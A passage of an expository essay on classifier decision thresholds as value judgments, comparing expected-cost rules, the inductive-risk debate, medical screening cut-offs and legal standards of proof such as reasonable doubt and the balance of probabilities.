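# Decision thresholds in AI classifiers as moral judgments: lessons from standards of proof and medical screening

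## What a decision threshold does and why it takes a value judgment

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. A binary classifier uses two categories, such as scans that show cancer and scans that don't, or fraudulent and honest payments. Many classifiers first compute a score for how strongly a case fits a category, then compare that score with a fixed cut-off called the decision threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system or the people using it act on the case, for example by alerting a radiologist or blocking a payment. If the score is below the threshold, they leave the case alone.

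Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more of the true cases but also flags more of the others, and raising it does the reverse. Whoever picks the threshold is therefore weighing harm to one group of people against harm to another, even if they don't think of it that way. Courts and doctors made such judgments long before classifiers existed. William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer is a judgment about how bad one error is compared with the other. A screening programme makes the same kind of judgment when it decides what share of women to call back for more tests.

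### Outcomes and scores

Each case can end in one of four ways. If the system acts on a true case, the result is a hit, or true positive, and if it leaves that case alone, the result is a miss, or false negative. Acting on a case it should have left alone is a false positive, and leaving it alone is a true negative. For a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier or more information about each case.

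A score need not be a probability. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, uses the textbook example of a bank that adds up an applicant's income, savings, age and so on, each multiplied by a weight, and lends if the total exceeds a number d. The total ranks applicants, but a total of 40 does not mean that an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying the loan.

Some classifiers produce scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities, but the scores can be read that way only if the classifier is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the cases that score 0.8 turn out to be true, and likewise for every other score. Good calibration doesn't make a classifier useful. If 1% of a population has a disease, a program that gives everybody a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify who has it. Calibration can also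 be lost when a model is used on a different population. A model fitted where 1% of cases are true will tend to give scores that are too low where 10% are. A threshold can still be applied to uncalibrated scores, but someone has to determine its effects by counting errors on cases with known answers.

### One classifier, two thresholds

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases (1%) are true. Threshold A flags 90% of the true cases (its sensitivity) and 5% of the rest (its false positive rate), which gives 90 hits, 10 misses and 495 false positives. Threshold B is stricter. It flags 70% of the true cases and 1% of the rest, which gives 70 hits, 30 misses and 99 false positives.

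Choosing A over B catches 20 more true cases and wrongly flags 396 more people, about 20 extra false positives for each extra case caught. A's average over everyone it flags is only 5.5 false positives per true case, but that average includes people whom B would also flag. The choice between A and B affects only the 416 people whom the two thresholds treat differently, of whom just 20 are true cases.

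Choosing a threshold by a standard performance measure still involves a value judgment. The comparison here includes three common measures and the option of flagging nobody. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true cases that are flagged (sensitivity) and the share of other cases that are not flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true.

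| | Hits | Misses | False positives | Positive predictive value | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | – | 99.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Threshold B | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% | 98.7% | 84.5% | 0.52 |
| Threshold A | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 0.26 |

Flagging nobody scores best on accuracy, which is why Karaca calls accuracy grossly misleading for rare conditions such as cancer. Policy B scores best on F1, and policy A on balanced accuracy. The rankings differ because each measure gives misses a different weight relative to false positives. Accuracy counts the two errors as equally bad, while balanced accuracy counts one miss as heavily as 99 false positives when 1% of cases are true. Anyone who picks a threshold by maximizing one of these measures accepts its weighting of the two errors.

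### The expected-cost rule

The price can be set openly instead. Let p be the probability that a case is true. Let C_FN be the extra cost of missing a true case, compared with catching it, and C_FP the extra cost of acting on a case that is not true, compared with leaving it alone. Acting carries an expected extra cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing carries one of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when

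(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and rearranging gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This is the two-category case of a principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that a classifier should predict the class with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold falls to 0.05. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss, it rises to 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so whoever sets the threshold doesn't have to put a sum of money on a missed cancer, but does have to decide how many false alarms would be equally bad.

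The rule gives the same result as the count in the example. Of the 416 cases between the two thresholds, 20 (4.8%) are true. Acting on these cases is worthwhile if the rule's threshold is below 4.8%, which is so exactly when a miss is more than 19.8 times as bad as a false positive.

The choice of which costs to count can matter more than the formula. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, report American estimates from 1991 for lead poisoning tests: $6,159 for a missed case, $4,361 for a case caught, $168 for a false alarm and $63 for a healthy person correctly cleared. A miss therefore costs $1,798 more than a catch, and a false alarm costs $105 more than a correct clearance, so the formula gives a threshold of about 5.5%. But most of the cost of a miss is indirect, an estimate of lost human capital. If only direct medical bills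 count, a missed case costs $63 and a caught one $1,463. Missing the disease then saves $1,400, and no probability of disease would justify acting. A payer responsible only for the medical bills would enter very different costs into the formula than a parent would.

Medicine had this rule by 1975, when the physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, if no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their answer as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This equals H / (H + B), which is the expected-cost rule with H as the cost of a false positive and B as the cost of a miss. In the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* as Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 paper, McNeil,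 Keeler and Adelstein pointed out that the right cut-off on a continuous test depends on whether the physician cares about health costs, financial costs or the information the test yields. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the case where a test is available. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. A classifier that sends middling scores to a human reviewer also has two thresholds, and its owner has to justify both.

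Djulbegovic and colleagues work through a case in which patients' values greatly change the threshold for treatment while the evidence stays the same. An anticoagulant drug prevents blood clots from recurring but can cause major bleeding. Based on the same trial data, a patient who thinks a bleed is exactly as bad as a clot should take the drug if the risk of another clot is above 5.9%, while a patient who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot should take it if that risk is above 0.3%. Surveys have found patients who hold each of these views.

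That patient, though, may both benefit from the treatment and suffer its side effects. With a classifier, the benefits and harms usually fall on different people. The traveller whom a security system stops by mistake is rarely the person it protects. Adding their losses together in one formula assumes that a gain to one can make up for a loss to the other. The expected-cost rule depends on that assumption, so it can't be used to justify it.

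A cut-off on a raw score also has to be adjusted for the base rate, the share of true cases among all those examined. A calibrated probability already takes the base rate into account. Kaivanto and Steel use a 1971 ratio, based on physicians' attitudes, under which a missed case of tuberculosis is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold probability is then 1/401, about 0.25%, in every country. They apply this ratio to a hypothetical and rather weak test. At a prevalence of 0.05%, their figure for the United States, the best cut-off flags 1.6% of healthy people and catches 14% of the sick. At 0.87%, their figure for Lusaka province in Zambia, it flags 78% of the healthy and catches 96% of the sick.

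If the base rate changes but the cut-off score stays the same, the values implied by that cut-off change. With 10% of cases true instead of 1%, moving from threshold B to threshold A in the earlier example adds only 1.8 false positives per extra case caught, so keeping B becomes much harder to defend. Tuberculosis is far more common in prisons than elsewhere, and Kaivanto and Steel note that testing prisoners at the general population's cut-off can amount to placing a lower value on their lives.

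### Inductive risk, and Jeffrey's reply

Philosophers of science have also studied this problem. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientific method itself requires ethical judgment, beyond any involved in choosing topics. He reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Carl Hempel later called the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

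Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to work that scientists do long before they reach a conclusion. Her best example is a set of rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists re-read the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the tumour counts changed. The seven experts of 1990 could not agree on the difficult slides and took votes. Calling every borderline slide benign will make dioxin look safer than it is and may harm public health, while calling them all malignant may burden industry with needless regulation. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading. Medical classifiers often learn from expert readings like these, so a bias towards one kind of error can enter the training data before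 the classifier has produced any score to apply a threshold to.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's starting point, arguing that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more confidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey does, so no single verdict can serve both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own values, though he allowed that the scientist could instead make a separate decision for each use.

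Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so still has to make a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his own view, and he admitted that such difficulties might defeat it, though he denied that they saved Rudner's view.

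Suppose a filter deletes social media posts without human review. If it estimates a 0.7 probability that a post breaks the rules, the post must still either stay up or come down, so somebody must already have chosen the probability at which the filter deletes a post. Jeffrey recognized this kind of choice. One of his own examples is a skater on a frozen lake, who can be more or less confident in the ice but cannot choose to fall in only part way. His method for such choices was to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and take the action with the larger total, which is equivalent to the expected-cost rule. His reply therefore leaves the value judgment to whoever acts.

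Jeffrey's division of labour suits classifiers well, since one model can then serve a doctor and a vet at different thresholds. But it needs a probability that doesn't depend on anyone's values, and Douglas's slides are a reason to doubt that one is always available. A mathematical result in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* supports that doubt. Given enough data, fitting a model first and setting the threshold afterwards is the best procedure if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, the best solution depends on how serious one kind of error is relative to the other. Models of tumours or of human behaviour are approximations, so in principle the relative seriousness of the errors matters for building the model as well as for setting the threshold. Ignoring it when building the model may often do little harm, though this will vary by application.

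A system that displays "high risk" instead of a number has already applied a threshold. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that for practical reasons they cannot communicate their results without making value judgments.

### Values inside the model

Karaca applies the argument to binary classifiers and holds that the judgment is made when they are built. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to minimize the total penalty for errors on past cases. In cost-sensitive training, the modeller first sets a penalty for each kind of error. A bank that prizes growth will set a higher penalty for turning away a good customer, while a bank that prizes security will set a higher penalty for lending to a bad one. The two banks will then get different models from the same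 data. The data can't determine which penalties are right, so the modeller has to bring in social values, ideally those of the people who will use the model.

He grants Jeffrey that once the test data and the measure are fixed, checking how well the model's predictions match the known answers involves no social values, but deciding whether that match is good enough for a given use does.

A defender of Jeffrey could answer that modellers can skip the table of penalties, as many do, train for well-calibrated probabilities, and leave users to weigh the errors. This avoids Karaca's argument to the extent that the model can get the probabilities right, so the disagreement depends largely on how good the model is. Karaca is less convincing when he says that the suitability of a performance measure is also free of social values. His point that F1 suits rare conditions better than some alternatives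 is fair. But in the 10,000 cases above, F1 is higher at threshold B and balanced accuracy is higher at threshold A, so whether 20 people with the condition go undetected depends on which measure the developer reports.

### Who picks the number

The developer may set the threshold during training. In the bank's model, the algorithm fits the cut-off d along with the other parameters, and the bank's managers may never see it as a separate choice.

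The threshold often comes from a default setting. Many developers build classifiers with scikit-learn, a free programming library. Its manual page *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* separates the statistical problem of predicting a probability from deciding what to do about it, much as Jeffrey did. Yet the library's standard prediction command also makes the decision, using a hard-coded rule that returns "yes" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. The manual describes such rules as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives the example of an insurance company whose best threshold was around 0.02. By the expected-cost rule, 0.02 is right if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false positive, and 0.5 is right if the two are equally bad. The library's tool for tuning the threshold maximizes balanced accuracy unless the developer chooses another measure. Scientists have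 long relied on defaults too. Douglas observes that researchers mostly take their level of statistical significance from the tradition of their field or from their software.

The organisation that deploys a classifier, such as a hospital or a police force, can reset the threshold if the vendor allows it. It is usually better placed than the developer to know the local base rate and whom the errors will affect. Front-line staff can also change the threshold in effect. A radiologist who sees the score can apply their own cut-off, while one who sees only alerts can raise the threshold by ignoring them but cannot lower it.

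These people bear different costs. Kaivanto and Steel ask whose costs a diagnostic threshold reflects: those of the patient, the practitioner, the hospital, the insurer or the national health system. They propose finding out by working backwards from the threshold. Given the base rate and how well the test separates the sick from the healthy, one can calculate the cost ratio that would make an existing threshold the right one. That ratio expresses values that would justify the threshold, but they may not be anyone's actual reason for choosing it. For example, a programmer may leave the setting at 0.5 without ever having thought about misses.

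## Criminal trials: proof beyond reasonable doubt

Criminal courts also have to act on uncertain evidence. Their equivalent of a decision threshold is the standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be before the court treats a fact as proved. Convicting an innocent person is a false positive, and acquitting a guilty one is a false negative. Across the English-speaking world, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Walen, who defends this standard in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (2015), notes that Germany, Sweden, Italy and the International Criminal Court also use it.

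In the United States, proof beyond a reasonable doubt has been a constitutional rule for criminal cases since the Supreme Court decided *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy did something that would be larceny (theft) if an adult had done it. The judge used the preponderance of the evidence standard, a lower standard that courts apply in most civil cases. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the state must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt and that this protection covers children accused of acts that would be crimes for adults.

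Justice William Brennan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, said that people should be confident the government cannot find them guilty without proving it to "utmost certainty". Walen thinks Brennan was exaggerating. He argues that if the Court had wanted certainty, it would have changed how trials work, for instance by excluding testimony from accomplices who have made plea bargains. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court cited research suggesting that older common-law rules had been stricter.

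The phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" may have begun as a way to make convictions easier. Walen follows the historian James Whitman, who holds that eighteenth-century jurors feared damnation if they condemned an innocent person, and that judges spoke of "reasonable" doubt to reassure them that they could safely ignore far-fetched doubts. Other historians, including Barbara Shapiro, dispute this account. Judges now use the same words mainly to stop juries from convicting too readily, so the wording alone doesn't determine how much doubt should lead to an acquittal.

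### Ten guilty people and one innocent

In the 1760s, William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Others have chosen very different numbers, and neither he nor they offered a calculation. The English judge Matthew Hale said five, his predecessor John Fortescue said twenty, and the medieval philosopher Maimonides said a thousand. Otto von Bismarck reportedly reversed the principle and would rather have seen ten innocent people suffer than one guilty person escape.

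The ten-to-one ratio can be a target for the number of errors, meaning that courts should wrongly acquit ten people for each one they wrongly convict. It can also be a comparison of harms, meaning that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals. Much of the confusion about the standard comes from treating these as the same claim.

In a separate opinion in *Winship*, Justice John Marshall Harlan observed that a lower standard of proof would free fewer guilty people but convict more innocent ones. He argued that the standard should therefore reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors, or how much harm each does. He thought that convicting an innocent person was far worse than letting a guilty one go, and that the criminal standard was based on this value judgment.

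### Two justifications for a high standard

Harlan cited the law professor John Kaplan, who had applied the expected-cost rule to verdicts in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Here D_I is the harm of convicting an innocent person (a false positive), and D_G is the harm of acquitting a guilty one (a miss). If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Using the rule doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

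In *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, DeKay (1996) explains that each harm has to be measured against the correct verdict for the same defendant because utility scales have no natural zero. Without that baseline, calling one outcome "ten times as bad" as another makes no sense.

The philosopher Larry Laudan tried to estimate these values for violent crime. According to figures that Walen quotes from him, a violent offender whom a jury wrongly acquits will commit about two more violent crimes a year, while a convicted one would have spent an average of 3.6 years in prison. Each wrongful acquittal therefore allows about seven violent crimes. Laudan thinks it reasonable to consider those seven crimes as bad as one wrongful conviction. If so, D_G and D_I are equal, and the threshold falls to 50%.

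That result is fragile because convicting the wrong person usually ends the search for the right one. If the police would otherwise have caught the real offender, a wrongful conviction allows the same seven crimes on top of the harm to the prisoner. By Laudan's own comparison, this doubles D_I and raises the threshold to 67%. Both figures are still well below 91%, so anyone who defends the usual standard by comparing harms has to explain why imprisoning one innocent person outweighs so many assaults and rapes.

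Walen accepts that this kind of calculation could plausibly lead to a low threshold, and takes that as a reason to reject the method, because it would sometimes justify punishing people who are probably innocent. DeKay notes that Kaplan had already seen an extreme version of the problem, in which a jury decides that convicting the defendant would do more good than harm whether or not they are guilty. Walen argues that punishment then becomes a pretext for deterring crime and locking up dangerous people.

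His own defence is retributive. He argues that the state may punish only people who deserve it, and that giving them what they deserve has some value even if it prevents no crime. Deterrence and public protection become relevant only after a court has established guilt, so they cannot help to decide how much proof is enough. That leaves the value of doing justice to a guilty person to be weighed against the whole harm to an innocent person.

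Walen considers the value of deserved punishment real but modest, since people often admire mercy and governments fund roads and schools before prosecuting every suspect. He imagines a rapist who will never offend again and whose victim does not want him to suffer. It would be unjust for this man to escape punishment, but Walen finds it hard to care about that as much as about an innocent man spending ten years in prison for rape. He puts the threshold for conviction at around the customary 90%, and admits that the figure is his own judgment.

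Kaplan and Walen use the same formula but disagree about which harms belong in it. Walen counts everything an innocent prisoner suffers in D_I, the harm of convicting an innocent person, but leaves the future victims of wrongly acquitted offenders out of D_G, the harm of acquitting a guilty one. His argument depends mostly on this exclusion. The argument is persuasive about what makes punishment legitimate, but it is a less persuasive reason to ignore the people a wrongly acquitted murderer goes on to kill.

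### Why a 91% threshold doesn't free ten guilty people for each innocent one convicted

DeKay showed that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how sure jurors must be to convict, how well they distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones, and what share of defendants are guilty. The same threshold of certainty can therefore produce any ratio, including one with more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. Many lawyers have wrongly assumed that if jurors convict only when they are at least 91% sure, courts will make ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction.

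Suppose 1,000 people are tried by juries that judge the probability of guilt perfectly and convict whenever it is above 91%. The outcome depends on the strength of the cases that reach the juries.

| Probability of guilt | Convicted | Wrongful convictions | Wrongful acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| 95% for 500, 80% for 500 | 500 | 25 | 400 |

If each of 1,000 defendants is 95% likely to be guilty, the juries convict them all, including 50 who are innocent, so there are no wrongful acquittals. If 500 of the defendants are instead 80% likely to be guilty, the juries acquit those 500, of whom 400 are guilty, and convict the other 500, of whom 25 are innocent. That is 16 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The ratio changes even though the juries correctly apply the same threshold both times.

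The ten-to-one ratio does hold for cases exactly at the threshold. If 11 defendants each have a 10/11 chance of being guilty (about 91%), acquitting them all would on average free ten guilty people and spare one innocent person. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would be indifferent between convicting and acquitting them all. Most defendants are not exactly at the threshold, and the threshold doesn't determine how many are far above or below it.

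A court could force the overall ratio to be ten to one, but only by making decisions it ought to regret. With 1,000 defendants who are each 95% likely to be guilty, it would have to acquit about 345, despite having equally strong evidence against them as against the rest. This would free about 328 guilty people and spare 17 innocent ones. The court would free 19 guilty people for each innocent person spared, after saying it would accept at most ten. DeKay concludes that it is a mistake to want a fixed ratio of errors, but he does not object to a probability threshold as such. He also defends Harlan against critics who thought the judge had made this mistake. Harlan had claimed only that a lower standard reduces wrongful acquittals relative to wrongful convictions, which is correct.

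Real juries judge probabilities imperfectly, and judges keep some relevant evidence from them. The cases they see are also unrepresentative, because prosecutors drop weak cases and many guilty defendants plead guilty. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) describes a hypothetical prosecutor who charges 100 people against whom the evidence is about 91% convincing. All 91 guilty people accept plea bargains, and the nine innocent ones insist on a trial, where juries convict them all. Everyone on trial is innocent, yet each jury sees a strong case. The article says that this outcome still satisfies the ten-to-one ratio, but that is wrong. The 91 guilty people are in prison, so there are nine wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals. Although it discusses DeKay's work at length, the article makes the easy mistake of confusing the share of convicted people who are guilty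 with the ratio between the two errors.

### Whether to give jurors a number

American courts have mostly refused to put a number on reasonable doubt. Nevada's supreme court said in 1983 that the concept was "inherently qualitative", and that quantifying it might lower the prosecution's burden and confuse jurors. The federal appeals courts for the Fourth and Seventh Circuits tell trial judges not to define the phrase at all. Shealy's *A Reasonable Doubt About "Reasonable Doubt"* criticizes the Supreme Court for allowing such bans while letting other courts use definitions that contradict each other.

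When judges do explain the standard, they usually replace one phrase with another. Under a model instruction that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg praised in 1994, jurors are to convict if they are "firmly convinced" of guilt and acquit if they see a "real possibility" of innocence. In England, the 2010 handbook for judges instructed them to tell jurors that the prosecution proves its case if they are "sure" that the defendant is guilty, and a note to the judges explained that being sure was the same as having no reasonable doubt. Pi and colleagues object to the American wording on the grounds that a juror who wonders how much doubt is reasonable will also wonder what counts as "firmly" convinced.

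Researchers have asked judges to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. Simon and Mahan (1971) describe a postal survey of American judges in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, and the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff published another survey in 1982. The average answer in McCauliff's survey was about 90%, but the judges disagreed widely: 56 said 90%, 31 said 95%, 21 said 100%, 14 said 80% and one said 50%. If a defendant were 90% likely to be guilty, the judges who answered 80% would convict and those who answered 95% would acquit. Taken literally, a 100% threshold would allow hardly any convictions. Judicature's *Legal Standards by the Numbers* describes a case in which a court relied on a survey of this kind, though a dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

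The best evidence for numerical instructions comes from an experiment that Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton published in 1985. They gave mock jurors the same facts and changed only the instruction about the standard of proof. Some jurors heard a legal definition and others heard a percentage. Pi and colleagues report how often each group found for the plaintiff or prosecution:

| Standard | Legal definition | Percentage |
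|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 31% | 66% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 38% | 52% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 43% | 31% |

A stricter standard should lead to fewer verdicts for the side that has to prove its case. Expressing the standards as percentages had this effect, but the legal definitions made no significant difference, and the small differences they did produce were in the opposite direction. Combining a definition with a percentage didn't produce the expected effect either. Real juries may take the words more seriously, since mock jurors don't have to send anyone to prison. Still, this experiment gives little support to the courts' long-held assumption that jurors can tell these phrases apart.

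Tribe (1971) made the classic case against numbers in *Trial by Mathematics*. He was writing about mathematical methods in trials generally, and argued that even if they made verdicts more accurate, they would conflict too much with other values. One of his worries, a practical one, was that a numerical standard would encourage lawyers to bring in statistical evidence, which jurors would misjudge. Pi and colleagues answer that such evidence is now common anyway, and that experts and opposing lawyers can correct mistakes about it.

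Tribe also feared that reasoning with probabilities would threaten the presumption of innocence, because a juror would have to start from some estimate of the defendant's guilt before hearing the evidence. Pi and colleagues reply that jurors behave as if they had such an estimate whether or not anyone mentions probability. They add that a judge who discussed the estimate openly could tell jurors to start low and to disregard the defendant's race.

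Tribe's deepest objection was about respect. When the state demands the greatest certainty it can reasonably get, it shows the defendant that it will not sacrifice them to other people's interests. Announcing that it will accept a 5% chance of error conveys roughly the opposite. Pi and colleagues point out that the word "reasonable" already allows for some error, and suggest that few defendants would mind the affront if stating the standard as a number improved their chances of acquittal. In Kagehiro and Stanton's experiment, doing so raised the acquittal rate under the criminal standard from 57% to 69%. This doesn't quite answer Tribe, who was concerned with what the state says to a person it may be about to imprison wrongly. But the court imposes a risk of error on the defendant even if it doesn't state it, and the defendant may be worse off for not knowing how large that risk is.

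Judge Richard Posner raised a different difficulty in 1988. He thought that a juror's estimate of the probability of guilt would usually "float free of check and context". A weather forecaster can check how often it rained after forecasts of 90%, but a juror serves on a few cases at most and never learns whether the defendant was guilty. Telling jurors to convict only if they are at least 95% sure may therefore not produce verdicts that are right 95% of the time. Walen concedes that jurors can't tell 90% from 95%, but thinks they can tell very strong evidence from moderately strong evidence, and that there would be no point in having juries if they couldn't.

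Some scholars think the vagueness is useful. Erik Lillquist argued in 2002 that the harms of the two errors differ from case to case, and that an unclear instruction lets jurors adjust the standard accordingly. If they did this well, jurors who heard the same case would settle on similar standards, but Pi and colleagues cite experiments in which jurors' standards differ widely. Walen has some sympathy with letting the jury weigh what is at stake, since that brings in the community's sense of justice. He would test different instructions on mock juries first, and accepts that a target percentage might work best. Laudan objects to the whole formula. According to *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, he holds that it isn't a genuine standard of proof, because it measures jurors' confidence instead of the strength of the evidence, and that it leads to the acquittal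 of many guilty people. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because the second assumes that the formula sets too high a level of proof, while the first implies that it sets no definite level.

Even if jurors should have a number, someone must choose it. Pi and colleagues want the number that minimizes the expected social cost of wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and suggest that courts take it from what judges have already said about Blackstone's ratio. That suggestion is the weakest part of their proposal. Their list of American jurisdictions gives 83% for Alabama, 90% for California and 98% for Idaho, where a court had spoken only of "many" guilty people. For Illinois, Massachusetts and several other states they can derive only a minimum of 50%, because the courts there have said that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, but not how much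 worse. Judges who quoted a famous saying were probably not estimating social costs. They also have not wanted jurors to apply it. In 1887 Indiana's supreme court upheld a trial judge's refusal to tell a jury about Blackstone's ten guilty people.

### How courts control the standard, and how often it fails

People disagree about what the standard means, but several of its features make it unusually open to challenge. Judges state it aloud in court, in front of the defendant. The law fixes it before the trial starts, a practice the Supreme Court later insisted on in *Santosky v. Kramer*, a case about parental rights. Neither the prosecutor nor the police can lower it when a case is weak. In a jury trial, ordinary citizens with no stake in the result decide whether the evidence meets it.

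A convicted person can appeal over how the judge explained the standard. In *Cage v. Louisiana* (1990), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the judge had equated reasonable doubt with "grave uncertainty" and "actual substantial doubt", which could have led jurors to convict on too little evidence. In *Victor v. Nebraska* (1994), it made such appeals harder to win by asking whether the instructions as a whole had misled the jury. Appeal courts can also overturn a verdict if no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence.

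Appeal courts can't check how much doubt the jurors tolerated. American juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so a jury that convicted when it was 60% sure of guilt leaves the same record as one that insisted on 99%. Walen cites studies in which jurors often took the criminal standard to mean little more than a preponderance of the evidence.

Legislatures can also weaken the standard without rewording it, by changing what the prosecution has to prove. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let New York require defendants to prove extreme emotional disturbance, a defence to murder. If the state had instead made the absence of such a disturbance part of the crime, the prosecution would have had to prove that absence beyond a reasonable doubt. Teichman (2018) sees a similar effect in some specially designed offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter penalties.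 On this view, the criminal law already has several thresholds, with lighter punishments where the risk of error is greater.

Nobody knows how many innocent people courts convict, because an exoneration requires someone to keep investigating after the trial, and in most cases nobody does. *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (Gross et al., 2014) studies American death sentences because lawyers and courts examine them far more thoroughly than other convictions. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated by the end of that period.

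The true rate must be higher, partly because many prisoners leave death row for an ordinary prison sentence, after which their cases attract much less attention. The researchers accounted for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study early. They treated exoneration as the outcome and removal from the threat of execution as dropping out. They estimated that if everyone had stayed under sentence of death indefinitely, at least 4.1% would have been exonerated. They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, since some innocent prisoners never prove it.

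The 4.1% figure can't simply be applied to burglary or fraud, where the evidence, the pressure to convict and the use of plea bargains are all different. It is also weak evidence of the threshold that jurors used. If juries judged probabilities perfectly and convicted only above 91%, fewer than 9% of the people they convicted would be innocent, which is consistent with 4.1%. But 4.1% is also consistent with a threshold of 70%, if most of the cases were much stronger than that.

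Wrongful acquittals are even harder to count. An acquittal usually ends the investigation, and in the United States the state cannot normally try the person again for the same crime. Many of these acquittals are also legally correct. A jury that acquits a guilty person because it is only 80% sure of guilt has followed the judge's instructions. Wrongful convictions have been measured only for death sentences, and wrongful acquittals hardly at all, so nobody can say whether American courts come near Blackstone's ratio of ten to one.

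## Civil cases: proof on the balance of probabilities

Most civil cases are disputes over money between private parties. To win, the claimant only has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. The threshold is just above 50%, so the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A false positive is a finding against a defendant who did nothing wrong, and a false negative is the rejection of a valid claim.

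The usual defence of this threshold is that the two errors are equally bad. Justice Harlan took this view of suits for damages in *Winship*. Suppose a cyclist sues a driver for $10,000. If the court wrongly finds for either one, the other ends up $10,000 worse off than they should be. When the two errors are equally bad, the expected-cost rule gives a threshold of 0.5.

When the two kinds of error are equally bad, the least harmful threshold is the one that produces the fewest errors. Suppose a court hears 300 claims and accurately judges how likely each is to be valid. A hundred are 40% likely to be valid, a hundred are 60% likely and a hundred are 80% likely.

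| Threshold | Wrongly upheld | Wrongly rejected | Total errors | Total cost if wrongly upholding a claim is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 | 0 | 120 | 360 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 220 |
| 75% | 20 | 100 | 120 | 160 |
| 90% | 0 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

The 50% threshold produces the fewest errors. But if wrongly finding against a defendant is three times as bad as rejecting a valid claim, the expected-cost rule gives a threshold of 75%. That threshold produces 20 more errors but less total harm, because fewer of them are wrongful findings against defendants.

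### A middle standard for losses worse than money

American courts also use a standard between the civil and criminal ones, usually called clear and convincing evidence. Lawyers often put it at around 75% probability, though the Supreme Court has not given a number. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court explained when the Constitution requires this standard. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough, while Addington argued for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

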